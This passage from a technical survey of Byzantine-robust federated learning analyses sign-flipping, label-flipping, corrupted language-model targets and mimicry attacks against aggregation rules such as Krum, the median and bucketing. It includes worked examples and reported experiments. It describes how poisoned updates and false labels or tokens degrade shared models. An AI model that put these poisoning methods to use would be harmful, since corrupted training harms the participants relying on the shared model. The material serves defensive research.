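When the noise is three times as long as the honest mean, the attack succeeds against Krum at every strength up to about 8.9. Worker momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ shortens the noise by a factor of about 4.4, which lowers the limit to about 1.3, so weaker attacks still succeed. Momentum does not average out the differences between clients' data in the same way.

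### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Xie and colleagues tested both rules on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, batches of 50 images per client and a small network of four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They ran every experiment ten times and averaged the results. In the first runs the paper reports, training proceeds normally until epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass over the data). Malicious clients then replace 12 of the honest ones in the median runs and 11 in the Krum runs, the most that each rule is supposed to tolerate.

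| Strength ε | Median (12 of 25 malicious) | Krum (11 of 25 malicious) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Defends | Not tested |
| 0 | Stops making progress | Not tested |
| 0.1 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.5 | Not tested | Fails |
| 1 | Not tested | Fails |
| 10 | Fails | Defends |

The result at $\varepsilon = 0$ surprised them because the malicious clients were sending only zeros. The ordering argument explains it. In any coordinate where the 13 honest values include both positive and negative numbers, the 12 zeros fall between them and make the median exactly zero, so the model hardly moves. At $\varepsilon = -10$, the malicious clients exaggerate the honest mean instead of opposing it, and the median has the correct sign.

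These findings also explain two reassuring earlier results, which came from tests that didn't put the malicious updates where they would hurt the rule being tested. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against an "omniscient" attacker that sent the opposite of the gradient, scaled to a large length. Krum withstood this attack because it is full negation with a large $\varepsilon$, and Krum ignores updates of that kind. Yin and colleagues tested the median against clients with wrong labels, whose updates probably fell on both sides of the honest values in each coordinate and so partly cancelled.

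In this experiment, malicious clients made up 44% or 48% of the total, more than twice the 20% common in later tests, and clients sent raw gradients without momentum. The experiment shows that the median and Krum can fail within the limits their designers set, but it gives little indication of how much accuracy they lose to a smaller group of attackers.

### When a small or a large ε does more harm

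The most harmful $\varepsilon$ depends on the server's rule. Against the plain average, harm grows with $\varepsilon$ without limit, so the attacker should send the largest multiple it can. Against Krum, the attacker should send the largest multiple that Krum will still select. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a successful attack moves the model back by only a tenth of an honest step. Against the median, harm grows until the malicious values leave the honest range and then stays constant. The geometric median behaves similarly because an update's pull on it doesn't depend on distance, and centred clipping caps each client's pull at $\tau/n$.

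Malinovsky and colleagues tested the geometric median after bucketing updates in pairs. They trained an 11-million-parameter image network on CIFAR-10 with 5 malicious clients among 25, strongly uneven data ($\alpha = 0.1$) and worker momentum. With a server that rescales every step to the same length, accuracy averaged over the ten classes was 49.0% without attackers, 42.3% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 34.8% at $\varepsilon = 1$. The attack reduced accuracy about twice as much at $\varepsilon = 1$ as at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, whereas a test on Krum alone would suggest that the smaller $\varepsilon$ does more damage.

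Their paper also found that simple averaging matched or beat the geometric median under the milder attacks. The cancellation formula can explain this for the two full-negation settings. With 5 malicious clients among 25, the average shrinks to 0.78 of the honest mean at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and to 0.6 at $\varepsilon = 1$, but its direction does not change. A server that rescales its steps undoes the shrinkage. The average reverses only above $\varepsilon = 4$, where the same rescaling turns even a slight reversal into a full-size backward step. An averaging server can therefore pass this test at the usual strengths without any defence.

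At $\varepsilon = 5$ the geometric median also loses accuracy, but by very different amounts in two runs. With Muon, an optimiser that rescales the update of each weight matrix separately, a small vision transformer attacked from the first round reached 31.7% accuracy instead of 66.5%. The image network first trained for 500 rounds without attackers, then reached 85.0% after 200 more rounds under attack. It reached 91.4% when those 200 rounds also had no attackers. The two runs differ in network, learning rate and attack timing, so comparing them does not show how much the defender benefits when the attack starts late.

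### Detecting the attack

Averaging reduces noise, so the honest mean is shorter than a typical honest update. If the true gradient has length 1 and the noise in each update has length 3, a single update is about 3.2 long and the mean of 20 updates is about 1.2. The malicious vector at $\varepsilon = 1$ is less than half as long as an honest update, so it passes a check for oversized updates. A plain sign flip produces a vector as long as an honest update.

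The malicious clients' copies are easier to spot because honest clients with different batches almost never send identical vectors. In MANDERA, a defence by Zhu and colleagues, the server replaces the values in each coordinate with their ranks and sorts the clients into two groups by their ranking patterns. When $\varepsilon$ is small and the gradients are noisy, a full-negation client ranks near the middle in almost every coordinate, while an honest client's rank varies widely. Zhu and colleagues prove that the method detects the attackers perfectly under certain conditions, including that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Attackers can disguise exact copies by adding a little noise to each, but this raises their Krum scores.

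## Label-flipping attacks

A label-flipping client trains normally, but on data with wrong labels. For example, a client holding images of handwritten digits may relabel every 3 as a 6, then compute its gradient as an honest client would and send it unaltered. The attack requires control only of the data, so an insider who can tamper with the labels could carry it out without changing the training software, seeing other clients' updates or knowing the aggregation rule. Careless labelling can have the same effect. In *BRFID* (2026), a test of shared training for network intrusion detection, one participant marks attack traffic as harmless and so contributes 100 corrupted decision trees to a shared model of 300.

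The drawback for the attacker is that it cannot send any vector it likes. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, give the gradient for the output layer, the last layer of a classifier. For one image, the gradient of the weights that feed class $j$ is

$$(p_j - t_j)\,x.$$

Here $x$ is the vector of features that reaches the output layer, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to class $j$, and $t_j$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. A false label moves the 1 to another class but does not change $x$ or $p_j$. The multiplier $p_j - t_j$ lies between −1 and 1, so a label-flipping client cannot copy the attacker in the first section, who sent −26 to outweigh three honest values.

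### Rules for changing the labels

Papers use the name "label flipping" for several rules. With $L$ classes numbered from 0 to $L-1$, the common rules relabel a picture of a 3 as follows.

| Rule | New label for a 3, with ten classes |
|---|---|
| Reversed order: $l$ becomes $L-1-l$ | 6 |
| Cyclic shift: $l$ becomes $l+1$, and the last class becomes 0 | 4 |
| Neighbour swap: 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on | 2 |
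| Random label | Any digit |
| One class to another | Changes only if 3 is the chosen class |
| Least probable label | The digit the current model considers least likely |

In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026), 10 of 50 clients apply the cyclic shift throughout training. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues also use it in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025). All the robust rules they tried handled it about equally well, so they put those results in an appendix and concentrated on sign-flipping and another attack.

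The flipping rule affects how much the wrong labels reinforce one another. Under the reversed order, the cyclic shift or the neighbour swap, all malicious clients give examples of a class the same wrong label, which competes directly with the correct one. Random labels spread the same number of errors over many classes.

Relabeling one class as another does damage that barely shows in overall accuracy. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) relabels circles as donuts while ten clients jointly fine-tune an image classifier. With one malicious client, which held only 2.2% of the circle images, the final model mistook 0.6% of test circles for donuts. With three malicious clients, which held 64.3% of the circles, it mistook 12.6%, but overall accuracy fell only from 97.64% to 96.48%. FLTrust, which uses clean data held by the server, reduced the 12.6% error rate to 0.8%.

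### One image at two stages of training

With ten classes, an attacker using the reversed-order rule labels a picture of a 3 as a 6. The honest and flipped gradients both multiply the same feature vector $x$ by one multiplier $p_j - t_j$ per class, so we can compare the gradients by comparing only their ten multipliers.

At the start of training, the model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. The honest multipliers are −0.9 for the 3 and 0.1 for each of the other nine digits, while the flipped multipliers are −0.9 for the 6 and 0.1 for the rest. Both sets have a squared length of $0.81 + 9 \times 0.01 = 0.90$. Their inner product is $-0.09 - 0.09 + 0.08 = -0.10$, so the cosine is $-0.10/0.90$, or about −0.11.

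Later the model gives the 3 a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine digits. The honest multipliers shrink to −0.1 for the 3 and 0.011 for the others. The flipped multipliers are 0.9 for the 3, −0.989 for the 6 and 0.011 for the other eight digits.

| | Every digit at 0.1 | True digit at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the honest multipliers | 0.95 | 0.105 |
| Length of the flipped multipliers | 0.95 | 1.34 |
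| Flipped length divided by honest length | 1 | 12.7 |
| Cosine between the two | −0.11 | −0.71 |

The attack therefore changes as training proceeds, although the client does the same thing in every round. Early on, its gradient is as long as an honest one and almost at right angles to it. Later it is much longer and points largely the opposite way, rather like an enlarged sign flip. The relative length grows mostly because the honest gradient shrinks as the model learns to classify the picture correctly. If the model gave the true digit a probability of 0.99, the attacker's gradient would be about 133 times as long as the honest one.

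A sign-flipped update, by contrast, has a cosine of −1 with the client's true update in every round. A server that inspects only the early rounds may therefore catch a sign-flipping client and miss a label-flipping one. LFighter, a defence designed for label flipping, relies on the later stage because the gap between honest and poisoned gradients widens during training. It clusters the clients' output-layer gradients and discards the smaller, denser cluster. Real updates average over many images, including some that the model still gets wrong, so the contrast is weaker than for this single image.

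### What the plain average learns

Suppose three clients in ten flip this label and all ten hold the same mixture of digits. For pictures of a 3, the averaged multiplier is $p_3 - 0.7$ for the 3 and $p_6 - 0.3$ for the 6. Training settles where both are zero, so the model gives probability 0.7 to the 3 and 0.3 to the 6. It is less confident than it should be, but it still classifies the picture as a 3.

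When the model gives every digit a probability of 0.1, the averaged gradient has a cosine of 0.91 with the honest one, so early training is nearly normal. If the probability of the true digit reaches 0.9, the cosine falls to −0.60 and the averaged gradient moves that probability back towards 0.7. In this idealised setting, plain averaging withstands any minority of label-flipping clients. Random labels do even less harm, because 30% of wrong labels spread over nine digits leaves each wrong digit with only about 3%.

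The argument depends on the malicious clients holding a minority of the examples of each class, which may not hold when data is heterogeneous across clients. If they hold most of the 3s and label them as 6s, the averaged model learns to classify 3s as 6s.

### When averaging beats the robust rules

Peng, Li and Ling (2024), in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved a theorem about the limits of this attack. In their setting, a malicious client may change any fraction of its labels but otherwise follows the training procedure. Their motivating example is a spam filter that learns from users' reports, where a hostile user can mark spam as legitimate but cannot alter the software that computes the update.

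The theorem compares two distances. The first, $\xi$, is the farthest that any honest client's gradient can lie from the honest mean, so it measures heterogeneity. The second, $A$, is the farthest that a label-flipping client's gradient can lie from the honest mean. A robust rule has quality $\kappa$ if its output is never farther from the honest mean than $\kappa$ times the distance of the farthest honest update. If the error function is smooth and the learning rate $\eta$ small enough, then after $T$ rounds

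$$\lVert\nabla f(\hat\theta)\rVert^2 \le \frac{8\,(f(\theta_0)-f^*)}{\eta T} + \begin{cases}10\,\kappa^2\xi^2 & \text{for a robust rule}\\ 10\,\delta^2A^2 & \text{for the plain average.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the error on the honest clients' data, $f^*$ is a lower bound on that error, $\theta_0$ is the starting model, and $\hat\theta$ is the model from the round with the shortest aggregate. With enough training, the first term disappears but the second remains.

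Plain averaging has the better guarantee when $\delta A < \kappa\xi$. Peng and colleagues also proved that $\kappa$ is at least the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1. With one malicious client in ten, even a robust rule that reaches this bound has $\kappa = 0.125$, so averaging has the better guarantee whenever $A < 1.25\xi$. If all honest clients hold the same data, $\xi$ is close to zero and the robust rules have the better guarantee.

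The result is useful only if $A$ and $\xi$ can be of similar size. Peng and colleagues proved this type of limit for softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer. If the features are non-negative, as pixel brightness is, both distances have an upper limit of the same form, $2\sqrt{L}$ times the length of the longest of the clients' average feature vectors. When each class belongs to a single client, $\xi$ comes close to that limit, so $A$ cannot be much larger. For neural networks, they found the same pattern in experiments but did not prove it.

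When $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order, the remaining error, ignoring constants, is $\delta^2\xi^2$ for the average and $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ for the trimmed mean. The extra factor is 1.6 when the malicious fraction $\delta$ is 0.1 and 25 when it is 0.4. Centred clipping has an error of $\delta\xi^2$, ten times the average's at $\delta = 0.1$. In a longer 2025 version of the paper, Peng, Li and colleagues extended the theory to small batches and worker momentum, and proved that no algorithm that treats all clients alike can guarantee an error of smaller order than $\delta^2\min(A^2, \xi^2)$. So when the data are highly heterogeneous, the plain average is as good as any such algorithm, up to a constant.

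These are worst-case guarantees about gradients, so they do not say how much accuracy a defence will keep. The experiments used ten clients, one of them malicious, and two attacks: the reversed-order rule and the least probable label. Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression and a two-layer network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with three ways of dividing the data:

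- **Same mixture of classes on every client.** Nearly every rule came close to training without an attack. In the longer version, averaging was clearly the worst choice for softmax regression.
- **Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 1$.** For softmax regression the best defences were LFighter and FABA, a rule that repeatedly discards the update farthest from the mean. On CIFAR-10 the average did as well as these two, while the trimmed mean fell behind.
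- **One class per client.** Averaging was the best rule in every experiment, and in the neural networks the trimmed mean failed.

The formula for the output layer explains why the trimmed mean fails. When only one client holds pictures of a 7, it alone pushes the weights for class 7 towards recognising them, and all the others push the opposite way. The trimmed mean discards that client's value because it is the extreme one in those coordinates, whereas the average keeps it.

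No rule matched attack-free training on the one-class split. Part of that gap is unavoidable because the malicious client holds the only pictures of its class, so the honest clients cannot train the model to recognise that class.

Peng and colleagues also varied heterogeneity and attack strength together, using the two-layer network on MNIST. With $\alpha = 0.001$, averaging was the best rule whether the malicious client flipped none, 40%, 70% or all of its labels. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it was best when the client flipped up to 70%. They recommend averaging when the clients' data are sufficiently heterogeneous, or when the disturbance from the false labels is comparable to the differences between honest clients. This advice is safe only where clients cannot alter their updates, because a client that can do so can set the plain average to any value.

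### When averaging fails

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results for averaging. In its main test, 40% of the clients swap neighbouring labels throughout their data, and each client trains for three passes over its data before sending an update. The CIFAR-10 runs use 20 clients and ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, while the MNIST runs use 100 clients and a much smaller network. The table gives mean test accuracy over three runs.

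| Method | CIFAR-10, same mixture | CIFAR-10, α = 1 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | MNIST, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 42.1% | 44.2% | 43.8% | 49.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 62.9% | 57.9% | Not reported | 97.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 72.9% | 60.8% | Not reported | 98.7% |
| LFighter | 73.2% | 59.0% | 41.6% | 98.5% |
| FLTrust | 63.1% | 69.2% | 39.3% | 97.2% |
| AntiFLipper | 73.3% | 72.0% | 49.1% | 98.7% |

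On MNIST, the averaged model predicted the true label for about half of the test images and the attackers' label for 48.9%.

In AntiFLipper, the defence that Rahman and colleagues propose, each client reports how many examples of each class in its own data the current model classifies correctly. A client with flipped labels reports many errors, because the model mostly predicts the original labels. An honest client may also report many errors if it holds mainly difficult classes, so the server compares each report with the accuracy it would expect from that client's mixture of classes. It also compares the direction of each client's output-layer update with the median of all the clients' updates. Clients that keep failing these tests lose their influence and are then excluded, up to a limit of 40% of clients.

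The flipping rule does not explain the disagreement with Peng and colleagues. Reversing the order of ten labels also swaps them in pairs, 0 with 9 and 1 with 8, so the two attacks differ only in which classes they pair. The malicious fraction matters far more. Rahman and colleagues varied both the number of malicious clients and the share of labels that each one flips, on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 1$:

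| Malicious clients | Labels each one flips | Wrong labels overall | Plain average | AntiFLipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 10% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| 40% | 25% | 10% | 73.6% | 72.1% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| 30% | All | 30% | 61.0% | 72.4% |
| 40% | All | 40% | 44.2% | 72.0% |

Averaging matches or slightly beats the defence when at most a fifth of the labels are wrong, but collapses above that level. The one-in-ten attack of Peng and colleagues is well below it.

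Under the idealised argument above, averaging should still choose the right label at 40%, though only by 0.6 to 0.4. The results probably differ because of local training. The argument assumes one gradient per client per round, but three passes over the data let each client fit its own labels before the server combines the results, and the small margin leaves little room for error. Rahman and colleagues did not vary the number of passes, so their results don't show whether this is the cause.

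The two sets of results agree when client data are highly heterogeneous. At $\alpha = 0.1$ with 40% malicious clients, averaging beat both LFighter and FLTrust. AntiFLipper beat averaging by about five points, but its three runs had a standard deviation of almost twelve. Without attackers at the same level of skew, AntiFLipper did worse than averaging, reaching 54.3% compared with 57.6%.

AntiFLipper can also fail against malicious clients that train on false labels but report their accuracy on the true ones, an attack its main test does not include. With $\alpha = 1$, its check on update direction still caught every such client. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the defence found only one of 24 over the three runs, and its accuracy of 43.1% was no better than that of plain averaging.

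### Choosing which labels to flip

Of the fixed rules above, only flipping to the least probable label depends on the state of the model. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi studied how much harm an attacker can do by choosing its flips carefully. Their attacker sees the model and the gradients in every round and can change a limited number of labels within a limited share of the data, but it cannot alter the images or the updates. It picks the flips that turn the averaged gradient as far as possible from the honest one. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that, for softmax regression under plain averaging, their method finds the best choice for any single round, but they did not prove that a series of such choices does the most harm over a whole training run.

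Random flipping did consistently less damage than this attack when both changed the same number of labels, in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same mixture of classes on every client and six runs per setting. Access to more data also helped the attacker more than being allowed to flip more of the labels it already controlled, since a larger pool contains more examples whose false labels do serious harm.

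The chosen flips still worked on a two-layer network trained with the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean instead of the average, although the method for choosing them assumes averaging. They did nearly as much damage as ALIE, an attack that sets the malicious updates directly. Updates computed from real images with plausible labels can be similar enough to honest ones that these rules fail to exclude them.

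Two features of the comparison favour the label attack. The trimmed mean dropped only the top and bottom 10% of values, while the share of corrupted labels ranged from 5% to 45%, so in most settings there was more corruption than it could remove. ALIE ran at one fixed strength, and a different strength might have done more harm. Even so, the comparison is evidence against treating label flipping as the mild attack in a test suite. A defence that withstands labels flipped by a fixed or random rule may have been tested against a much weaker attack than label flipping can produce, although the stronger version requires an attacker who knows far more than the spam reporter in Peng and colleagues' example.

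### Corrupted targets in language models

The training targets of a language model are tokens (words or parts of words) instead of class labels. GPT-style models learn to predict the next token, and BERT-style models learn to restore tokens hidden during training. A malicious client can replace the correct target tokens and leave the text unchanged.

Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FedLNS*, tested this with 200 clients, of which the server sampled 20 in each of 200 rounds. Every malicious client replaced all its targets with random tokens. The study measures perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 1,000 tokens. For a GPT-style model trained from scratch on Wikipedia text, with the same kind of data on every client, perplexity rose as follows when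 the malicious fraction went from zero to 40%:

| Method | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28.0% |
| Averaging with a limit on update length | 48.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 36.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 18.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 16.7% |
| FLAME | 15.2% |
| FedLNS | 2.8% |

FLAME clusters the updates, limits their length and adds noise. FedLNS, the study's proposed defence, uses only each client's changes to the normalisation layers, small components that rescale the signals inside the network. It compares those changes with the latest recorded changes from every client seen so far, and drops the clients that deviate most.

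Averaging again did better than some robust rules, and the earlier mixture argument gives a reason. If 40% of the targets are random, a model that fits the mixture perfectly still gives each correct token about 60% of the probability it should have. That multiplies perplexity by at most 1/0.6, or 1.67, and the observed factor was 1.28. Limiting update length cannot help much against clients that send updates of ordinary length.

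Random client sampling makes this test harsher than one with 40% malicious clients in every round. With 80 malicious clients among 200 and 20 sampled at a time, malicious clients make up at least half of the sample in nearly a quarter of the rounds, when no ordinary robust rule has a guarantee. But Li and colleagues scored each run at its best checkpoint, which hides any later damage. All the models were weak, with a perplexity of 1,247 for FedLNS even without attackers. The percentages may not carry over to a well-trained language model, because its honest gradients would be much smaller and false targets would stand out, as the flipped 6 did at a confidence of 0.9.

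## Mimicry attacks

In a mimicry attack, every malicious client copies the update of one honest client and sends it as its own. If the target is client $i_\star$, each malicious client $j$ sends

$$x_j = x_{i_\star}.$$

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed the attack, which they called "mimic", in the paper that introduced bucketing. A copied update comes from real data and an honest calculation, so no message is false on its own. The attack does harm by over-counting one client's data. With 5 malicious clients among 25, the target's update arrives six times and makes up 24% of the messages, although the target is only one of 20 honest clients.

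Any check that scores updates one at a time gives a copy the same score as the original, whether the score is based on length, direction or agreement with clean data on the server. Adding up each client's updates over many rounds, as in SafeguardSGD, does not help either, because the attackers' sums equal those of the client they copy. A server that rejects the attackers on any of these grounds also rejects that honest client.

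However, the server can detect six identical vectors, keep one and drop the rest. As with full negation, attackers can disguise the copies by adding a little noise. The copies still have nearly the same effect as long as the noise is small compared with the differences between honest clients.

The attackers also have to see the target's update before they send their own. Waiting for one client is easier than collecting every honest update, as full negation requires.

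### The effect on the aggregate

With a malicious fraction $\delta$ and honest mean $\bar g$, the plain average becomes

$$\bar x = \bar g + \delta\,(x_{i_\star} - \bar g).$$

The average moves a fraction $\delta$ of the way towards the target. The attackers cannot push it further, because they send only vectors that an honest client has produced.

Plain averaging has a better guarantee than a robust rule against mimicry at every malicious fraction below one half. In the label-flipping theorem of the previous section, averaging had the better guarantee when $\delta A < \kappa\xi$. This condition always holds under mimicry, because the malicious clients' distance from the honest mean, $A$, is at most the honest clients' greatest distance, $\xi$, and a robust rule's $\kappa$ is always larger than $\delta$.

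Robust rules do worse because they favor updates that cluster together, and the copies form a cluster. If 12 of 25 clients are malicious, the target's update and its copies make up 13 of the 25 messages. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median then return exactly the target's update in every round, so the server in effect trains on one client's data.

### Choosing the client to copy

Any fixed honest client can serve as the target, but some do more harm than others. Karimireddy and colleagues choose one by watching the honest updates during a warm-up phase of about one epoch. The attackers first find the direction $z$, a vector of length 1, along which the honest updates vary most:

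$$z = \arg\max_{\lVert z\rVert = 1}\ \sum_{t}\ \sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \bigl(z\cdot(x_i^t - \mu)\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $x_i^t$ is client $i$'s update in round $t$ and $\mu$ is the average of all honest updates in the warm-up. The attackers then copy the client whose updates lie furthest along that direction in total:

$$i_\star = \arg\max_{i\ \text{honest}}\ \Bigl|\sum_t z\cdot x_i^t\Bigr| .$$

Summing over rounds before comparing clients largely cancels the noise from small batches but keeps the lasting effect of each client's data, so the rule tends to find a client with unusual data.

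Computing $z$ exactly would require the covariance of every pair of parameters, which is a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. The attackers avoid this with Oja's method, which stores only running estimates of $\mu$ and $z$. In each round, it adds the honest clients' deviations from $\mu$ to the estimate of $z$, weighting each deviation by how far it lies along the current estimate. After the warm-up, this version of the attack copies whichever client is furthest along $z$ in each round. If the clients hold very different data, the target will rarely change.

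### The ten-client example

In the worked example, suppose the three malicious clients copy the honest client with the lowest value, which is 0.4 in set A and −2 in set B. The ideal aggregate is 1.0.

| Rule | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Krum | 0.4 or 0.6 (tied) | −2 or −1 (tied) |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then median | 0.57 or 0.63 | −1.14 or −0.86 |

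In set A, every rule moves the model in the right direction. In set B, only the plain average does, and its step is a tenth of the proper size. The median falls to −0.5, the same value that sign-flipping at strength 4 produced, although no malicious client sent a value outside the honest range. Krum does worst of the basic rules because the four identical values are very close to their nearest neighbours.

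Nearest-neighbour mixing makes the median worse here. The copies are one another's nearest neighbours, so they stay together after mixing and pull nearby honest values towards them. (The two values in the last row depend on how the server breaks a tie between equally distant neighbours.)

The published targeting rule measures distance from zero, so in this example it would pick the highest client (1.6 in set A, 4 in set B) rather than the lowest. The median would then overshoot to 1.3 in set A and 2.5 in set B. With a single parameter, this only makes the step too long. In a model with many parameters, overshooting towards one client's data also turns the step away from the direction that suits the other clients' data.

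### An example with random signs

Appendix B of the bucketing paper gives a simple high-dimensional example. Each honest client holds a vector whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true mean is zero in every coordinate. The malicious clients all copy client 1. Karimireddy and colleagues simulated this with different malicious fractions and amounts of spread. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all had a larger error than plain averaging, and the geometric median did slightly better than the other two.

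Suppose 5 of 25 clients are malicious and all copy client 1, and the honest clients' signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Six clients, including client 1, then share the same sign in each coordinate, so the median has the opposite sign only if at least 13 of the other 19 disagree. That happens about 8% of the time, so the median agrees with client 1 in about 92% of the coordinates. With 25 honest clients and no copying, it would agree in 58%.

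Krum returns client 1's vector. The squared distance between two independent vectors of length $\sqrt d$ is about $2d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With these settings, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its 18 nearest neighbours. Client 1 and its copies each have five neighbours at distance zero, so their totals are about $26d$, compared with about $36d$ for any other client.

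Both rules output only +1 and −1, so their squared error is 1 per coordinate. The average gives client 1 a weight of 6/25 and each of the 19 others a weight of 1/25, so its squared error is $(36+19)/625$, or 0.088.

### Why similar data makes the attack nearly harmless

The random-sign example covers a single round. Over many rounds, the errors all point the same way and add up if client 1 keeps the same vector, but they largely cancel if the signs are redrawn each round, because the copied vector then keeps changing direction.

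Clients with similar data are close to the first case. The target's update differs from the honest mean mainly because of its random batch, so the difference changes from round to round. Copying it doesn't push the model in a consistent direction, but it does slow training, because the server averages fewer independent updates than it appears to. If 5 of 25 clients copy an honest client, the average is as noisy as that of about 11 independent clients, compared with 20 if the malicious clients stayed away.

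When clients hold different data, the difference between the target and the honest mean lasts as long as the target's data stay the same. Worker momentum cannot remove it.

### The MNIST tests

The main test used MNIST and 25 clients, 5 of them malicious. To make the data heterogeneous, Karimireddy and colleagues sorted the images by digit and split them in order into 20 equal parts, one for each honest client, so most clients held a single digit. They trained a small convolutional network for 600 rounds without momentum, repeated each run with three random seeds, and averaged the accuracy over the last 150 rounds. The table shows results under the mimic attack, with and without bucketing in pairs.

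| Rule | Similar data | One digit per client | Similar data, bucketing | One digit per client, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20% | 92.73% | 93.17% | 92.67% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% | 91.64% | 53.15% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% | 91.91% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 92.92% | 78.93% | 93.00% | 91.17% |
| Centred clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% | 93.17% | 92.56% |

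These figures come from the 2022 version of the paper, which tested older defences on an easy task. They match the pattern predicted above. When clients had similar data, every rule stayed within three points of plain averaging. With one digit per client, the three rules that look for a central update lost between 14 and 53 points, while plain averaging lost half a point.

Centred clipping came closest to the average, possibly because it behaved like averaging. A large clipping distance $\tau$ leaves most updates unchanged. Karimireddy and colleagues set $\tau = 10$ for runs without momentum and did not tune it for each attack.

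The test includes no run without attackers on the same split and for the same number of rounds, so it does not separate the harm done by copying from the harm done by heterogeneity. The harm from heterogeneity alone can be large. In the attack-free test described in the first section, robust rules fell between 9 and 18 points behind plain averaging on heterogeneous data. With similar data, the same rules scored between 97.72% and 98.62%, close to plain averaging's 98.79%.

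That attack-free test was harsh because the most common digit had about 500 times as many images as the rarest. Each digit had half as many images as the one before it in both the training and test sets, so the two most common digits made up about 75% of the images and the three most common about 87%. A model that learned little beyond these digits could therefore still score between 80% and 90%. Bucketing raised Krum's accuracy from 89.90% to 93.27% and the geometric median's from 82.60% to 97.34%.

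Krum was the best of the three central rules without attackers and by far the worst under mimicry, as expected if it is especially vulnerable to a cluster of copies. The comparison is only suggestive, because the attack-free runs used the uneven digits and lasted 4,500 rounds.

### Why bucketing helps

Bucketing works unusually well against this attack. A sign-flipped update corrupts its pair's average, but a copied update paired with another honest client's update gives the average of two honest updates, which may be a reasonable input to the aggregation rule. Before bucketing, 6 of the 25 inputs equal the target's update. After random pairing there are 13 inputs, and on average fewer than one consists of the target's update alone.

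Karimireddy and colleagues also recorded which update Krum selected in each round of a separate run with 20 clients, some of them flipping labels. Without bucketing, Krum almost always selected a malicious client's update. Larger buckets spread its choices more evenly across clients. Even after pairing, though, Krum uses the data of at most two clients per round, which helps to explain why it stayed almost 40 points below plain averaging in the mimicry test.

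Bucketing updates in pairs can double the malicious share of the inputs, so its guarantee requires fewer than a quarter of the clients to be malicious. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* therefore shrinks the buckets as the number of attackers grows. With 6 malicious clients among 17, each bucket holds one update and bucketing has no effect. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that heterogeneity leaves every defence with some error.

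### Sample-duplicating attacks

A separate line of papers uses almost the same attack under the name "sample-duplicating". In *Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data*, six malicious clients agree on one honest client and repeat its message in every round. The attack has this name because it amounts to giving the malicious clients copies of that client's training examples. The paper uses the attack only on heterogeneous data.

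Copying a target client's updates and copying its data are the same attack only if clients compute gradients on all their data. With random batches, a client with a copy of the target's data would draw its own batch and send a slightly different vector. An attacker who could obtain the data would then not need to see the target's updates, and the server would receive no identical messages.

Peng, Li and Ling (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error*, tested mimicry in training without a server. Each of 100 participants kept a model and exchanged it with its neighbours, and any two participants had a 50% chance of being connected. Twenty participants were malicious and sent their neighbours a copy of one honest participant's model. The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images,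 and each group of ten participants held the images of one class. The malicious participants held all the images of two classes, so the others could reach at most 80% accuracy.

Two methods based on the trimmed mean failed. Peng and colleagues' own two methods and an older one called DRSA came close to the 80% ceiling. In these three methods, each participant keeps training on its own data, and every neighbour pulls each of the participant's parameters towards the neighbour's value by the same fixed amount, however far apart the two models are. A neighbour that copies someone else's model can add to the pull towards that model, but it cannot remove the influence of the participant's own data. Accuracy fell when Peng and colleagues made the pull ten times larger or smaller. All the methods they compared lost accuracy as the fraction of malicious participants grew.

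The mimic test differs from the setup that produced the 80% ceiling because Karimireddy and colleagues divided all the training images among the honest clients, so the attack removed no data. When malicious clients hold data that nobody else has, part of the lost accuracy comes from the missing examples, and no aggregation rule can recover it.

Other papers use the attack to study the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) runs it with two malicious participants and the data spread evenly at random, so copying should hardly bias the updates. Copying could still widen the gap, because counting one participant's examples several times in effect means training on fewer distinct examples. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized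 Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same attack with two malicious participants out of ten and a Dirichlet split.

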